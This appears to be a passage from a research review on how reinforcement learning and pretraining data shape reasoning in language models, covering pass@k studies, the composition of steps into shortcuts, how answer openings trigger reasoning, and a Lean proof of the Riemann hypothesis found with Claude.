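The researchers also varied the prompt on one set of school mathematics problems. They found that accuracy after "Wait," was approximately

e × a₁ + (1 − e) × a₀

where e is the share of responses that acknowledge an error, a₁ is the accuracy after the fuller prompt "Wait, I made a mistake", and a₀ is the accuracy of responses that don't acknowledge an error when there is no added prompt. If e is 0.5, a₁ is 0.6 and a₀ is 0.2, for example, accuracy is 0.4. Reinforcement learning could therefore improve accuracy just by making the model acknowledge errors more often. The experiment doesn't show that pretraining alone produces long, self-correcting traces, since in the main tests the researchers supplied the "Wait,".

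### Whether reinforcement learning only makes success more frequent

Researchers often test whether reinforcement learning adds abilities by comparing pass@k, the number of problems a model can solve within k attempts, before and after training. A model that solves a problem with probability p per attempt succeeds at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. The table shows how training could raise accuracy on single attempts while reducing the number of problems a model can solve at all.

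| | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 5% | 5% | Almost 100% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models with one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew to the tens or hundreds. This held for mathematics, programming and problems that include images. On Minerva, a set of difficult mathematics and science problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters and 128 attempts at each problem solved about 9% more problems than the version trained by reinforcement learning did with the same number of attempts.

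Lucky guesses explain little of this. When the researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 of the hardest school problems it had solved, they found at least one valid solution to 24 of them. Memorization is a more serious concern, because several of the base models were from the Qwen2.5 family, whose training data probably included some of the mathematics tests. But the pattern also appeared on recent programming problems and in a Llama model.

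Fine-tuning on traces from a stronger model instead increased how many problems the model solved, however many attempts it was allowed. This suggests that new text can supply procedures that a model doesn't find through practice alone.

Later studies mostly agree. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a model got right only after training, and the base model solved all of them within 64 attempts. Longer training did produce what the study calls a modest genuine improvement in reasoning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on single attempts by 2.1 points but lowered its score with 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%, a difference of one problem if the test had 30.

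Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 publicly released models with the models they were trained from, all of which could already write long reasoning traces. Yang divided each change in accuracy into three parts: finishing within the token limit, answering correctly once finished, and solving problems that the starting model had finished but got wrong in all eight attempts. After subtracting the problems that only the starting model solved, the last part added at most 2.1 points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also checked 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem, and confirmed only about five.

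These results cover models with at most 32 billion parameters, and eight attempts are too few to find rare successes. But rare successes would strengthen Yang's conclusion by showing that the starting models could solve even more of the problems.

### When improved steps become a new ability

A base model may be able to carry out each step of a solution but have almost no chance of getting them all right in one attempt. If a problem needs 20 steps and the model gets each right half the time, it solves the problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 95%, it solves the problem in 36% of attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities in this way, by improving the basic steps until a model can combine them into solutions it almost never produced before.

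In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on invented word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then applied reinforcement learning. On problems of the same length, the models became more accurate on single attempts but solved no more problems when given 128 attempts at each. When the reinforcement learning used problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the pretraining range, the models solved up to 42% (apparently percentage points) more of the longer problems in 128 attempts. A solution counted only if every step was right, so lucky answers can't explain the gain.

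The models also needed some relevant pretraining. In another experiment, they learned to solve long problems in one setting, such as a zoo, but saw only two-step problems in another, such as a school. Reinforcement learning extended the ability to solve long problems to the second setting if the two-step problems made up at least 1% of the pretraining data, but not if they made up 0.1% or none of it. A small share of the pretraining data can therefore be essential for an ability that appears only after reinforcement learning.

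Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe give the best evidence that reinforcement learning can produce new procedures in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026). They pretrained a small model on chains of symbol replacements, such as replacing "dff" with "b", and then rewarded it for reducing a string to a given symbol. The hardest problems needed more replacements than the model could write within its 256-token limit. The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts.

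The model did so by combining steps, although its pretraining data contained only single replacements. For example, when the rules allowed "ae" to become "c" and "bc" to become "a", the model learned to turn "bae" directly into "a". The researchers knew all the rules, so they could check that these shortcuts were valid. They also found that the model reused them on other problems.

The arrangement of reductions in the pretraining data mattered more than their number. Models learned the shortcuts only if the data contained sequences of reductions. A model that saw about as many reductions, but fewer in sequence, mostly failed to learn the shortcuts. This resembles the finding that removing worked examples from small models' training data did far more damage than removing isolated arithmetic facts.

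Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, to simplify logic circuits. After fine-tuning on single steps only, the model rarely solved problems too long for its token limit, even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 57 of 160 such problems within 16 attempts, always using at least one valid shortcut. It also used a shortcut that training had neither demonstrated nor required, and applied it correctly in seven of nine circuits.

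Both experiments made problems hard by limiting answer length. The original models might have solved many of them if allowed longer answers, so the new ability is a shorter procedure for problems whose steps the models could already perform. Yang's method would count such gains as finishing within the limit, not as solving new problems. The dispute is therefore partly about whether combining those steps more efficiently counts as a new procedure.

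Evidence from inside the network is also mixed. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 features linked to reasoning that were inactive early in reinforcement learning and active by the end. This suggests that training built something new, but not that the model needed these features to solve problems it could not solve before.

### Changing the pretraining data

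In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) showed how much the outcome of reinforcement learning depends on the text a model was pretrained on. They pretrained models on mathematical documents and three sets of solved problems. Two sets had solutions written as programs, each set in its own style, and the third had solutions in ordinary language, so the researchers could tell which set each answer resembled.

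During reinforcement learning, the models quickly came to use mostly one style. Models with 150 million parameters usually shifted to the simpler programs, while those with 1 billion parameters tended to shift to ordinary language. The dominant style was usually the one that had given the most accurate answers. In one case, however, the larger model shifted to ordinary language although it had initially used that style least and had been more accurate with programs.

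The training improved more than the style of the models' answers. After reinforcement learning on school problems alone, one of the larger models scored 43.6% on the harder MATH-500 test, up from 33.4%. Its pretraining data had included synthetic problems similar to those in the test. A model pretrained without such problems improved only from 4.8% to 9.6%.

Pretraining data can also limit the benefit of later training. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, pretrained models with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens. For some models, solved problems and reasoning traces made up 20% of the data, while the baseline's data had none. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the best model trained with reasoning data averaged 56.7% on eight tests, compared with 37.9% for the baseline. Even after twice as much fine-tuning, the baseline scored lower than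 the weakest of the other models did after the ordinary amount.

The researchers say the advantage grows at each stage, but the scores they report on the same four mathematics tests suggest that reinforcement learning reduced it. The paper gives two figures for the baseline after fine-tuning, and the advantage shrinks with either figure.

| Average on four mathematics tests | Baseline | Pretrained with reasoning data | Gap in points |
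|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 34.5% or 42.8% | 64.7% | 30.2 or 21.9 |
| After reinforcement learning | 46.1% | 64.8% | 18.8 |

Part of the remaining advantage may come from repetition, because the best model had already seen the fine-tuning examples during pretraining. The added data also contained both answers and methods, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

### Tracing reinforced reasoning to documents

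These experiments show that whole categories of pretraining text affect what reinforcement learning achieves. Tracing the effect of a single document is harder than it was for the Command R models. Let θ₀ be the parameters after pretraining, θ₁ the parameters after reinforcement learning, and f the log-probability of the final model's completion. If a document gains a little extra weight ε in pretraining, the completion's log-probability changes at the rate

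df/dε = ∇f(θ₁)ᵀ J (dθ₀/dε)

where J describes how the final parameters change when the pretrained ones do. The Command R calculation in effect left out J, on the assumption that fine-tuning had changed little of importance. That assumption is much less safe for reinforcement learning. A document might make a successful attempt only slightly more likely, but training could then reinforce that kind of attempt thousands of times.

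In *Echo Chamber*, doubling the number of times one set of programs appeared in pretraining hardly changed the model's initial mix of styles. But reinforcement learning then led the model to settle on that set's style instead of another, and its accuracy fell. Influence scores calculated before reinforcement learning could easily have missed this effect.

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, traced part of the process by editing documents and retraining. Olmo-3-7B's score on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78% when they made its answers begin with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay". A version trained by reinforcement learning scored 75% without being given this opening. In the researchers' own training run, reinforcement learning raised the probability of the opening from 0.14 to 0.65. After the first few tokens, the models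 with and without reinforcement learning made similar predictions. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from how the answer begins.

Some of the opening's effect probably comes from mid-training, a stage after the main pretraining that uses selected data. In Olmo 3's mid-training data, 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces begin with "Okay". The researchers replaced that word with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token version of the data and retrained the model. When answers began with "Chicken", the retrained model's accuracy was 37.2%, compared with 2.4% for the model trained on the unedited data.

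This is strong evidence that particular documents determine which words trigger reasoning, but it doesn't show which documents taught the model the mathematics that follows. "Okay" had already improved accuracy before mid-training, and it still worked after the researchers removed it from the mid-training data. After "Okay", the model's internal states became more similar to those produced by synthetic reasoning traces, with no notable increase in similarity for text from the main pretraining stage. This doesn't establish that the traces influenced the model's reasoning, but sources such as StackExchange may matter less for models that also train on large numbers of machine-written traces.

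The results may not apply to all models. The researchers found no effective opening for Llama 3.1 8B, and they studied reinforcement learning applied directly to base models, without the fine-tuning stages that developers often add.

### What new proofs rule out

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported the result. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*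 (November 2026) describes computer checks by Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, that also confirmed it.

Claude can't have retrieved this proof of the Riemann hypothesis whole, because there was no proof to memorize. It could have learned from its training data only that most mathematicians believed the hypothesis, not how to prove it. This rules out the simplest retrieval account here, in which a model reproduces a stored solution. Random calculations with many steps had already ruled out that account for arithmetic, but a standard method is enough to solve those, whereas no document could have contained a complete plan known to work for the Riemann hypothesis.

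Claude could still have retrieved many of the parts. Mathematicians have written about the hypothesis for more than 160 years, and Lean's library Mathlib contains many proved theorems. A model might recall a theorem from these sources and use it in a new argument, much as it might recall 3 * 7 = 21 while solving a new problem with brackets.

The proof also doesn't show where Claude learned to choose and combine the parts. It could have learned this from published proofs, worked exercises in other fields, or its own successful attempts during reinforcement learning. Some of the ideas may also have come from outside the model. Alpöge, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*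 (2026) argues more generally that search, interaction or new information also contribute when reinforcement learning does create abilities. On that view, it would be a mistake to credit the result to any one stage of training.

Researchers could study the role of documents with a smaller open model and a less famous technique, such as proof by infinite descent, which shows that a solution would imply an endless series of smaller ones. They would remove every explanation and use of the technique from the training data, apply reinforcement learning with Lean as the checker, and test the model on theorems that are hard to prove any other way. If the model rediscovered the technique, documents about it would not be necessary. If it failed, the researchers could restore the explanations and the worked proofs separately to see which the model needed.
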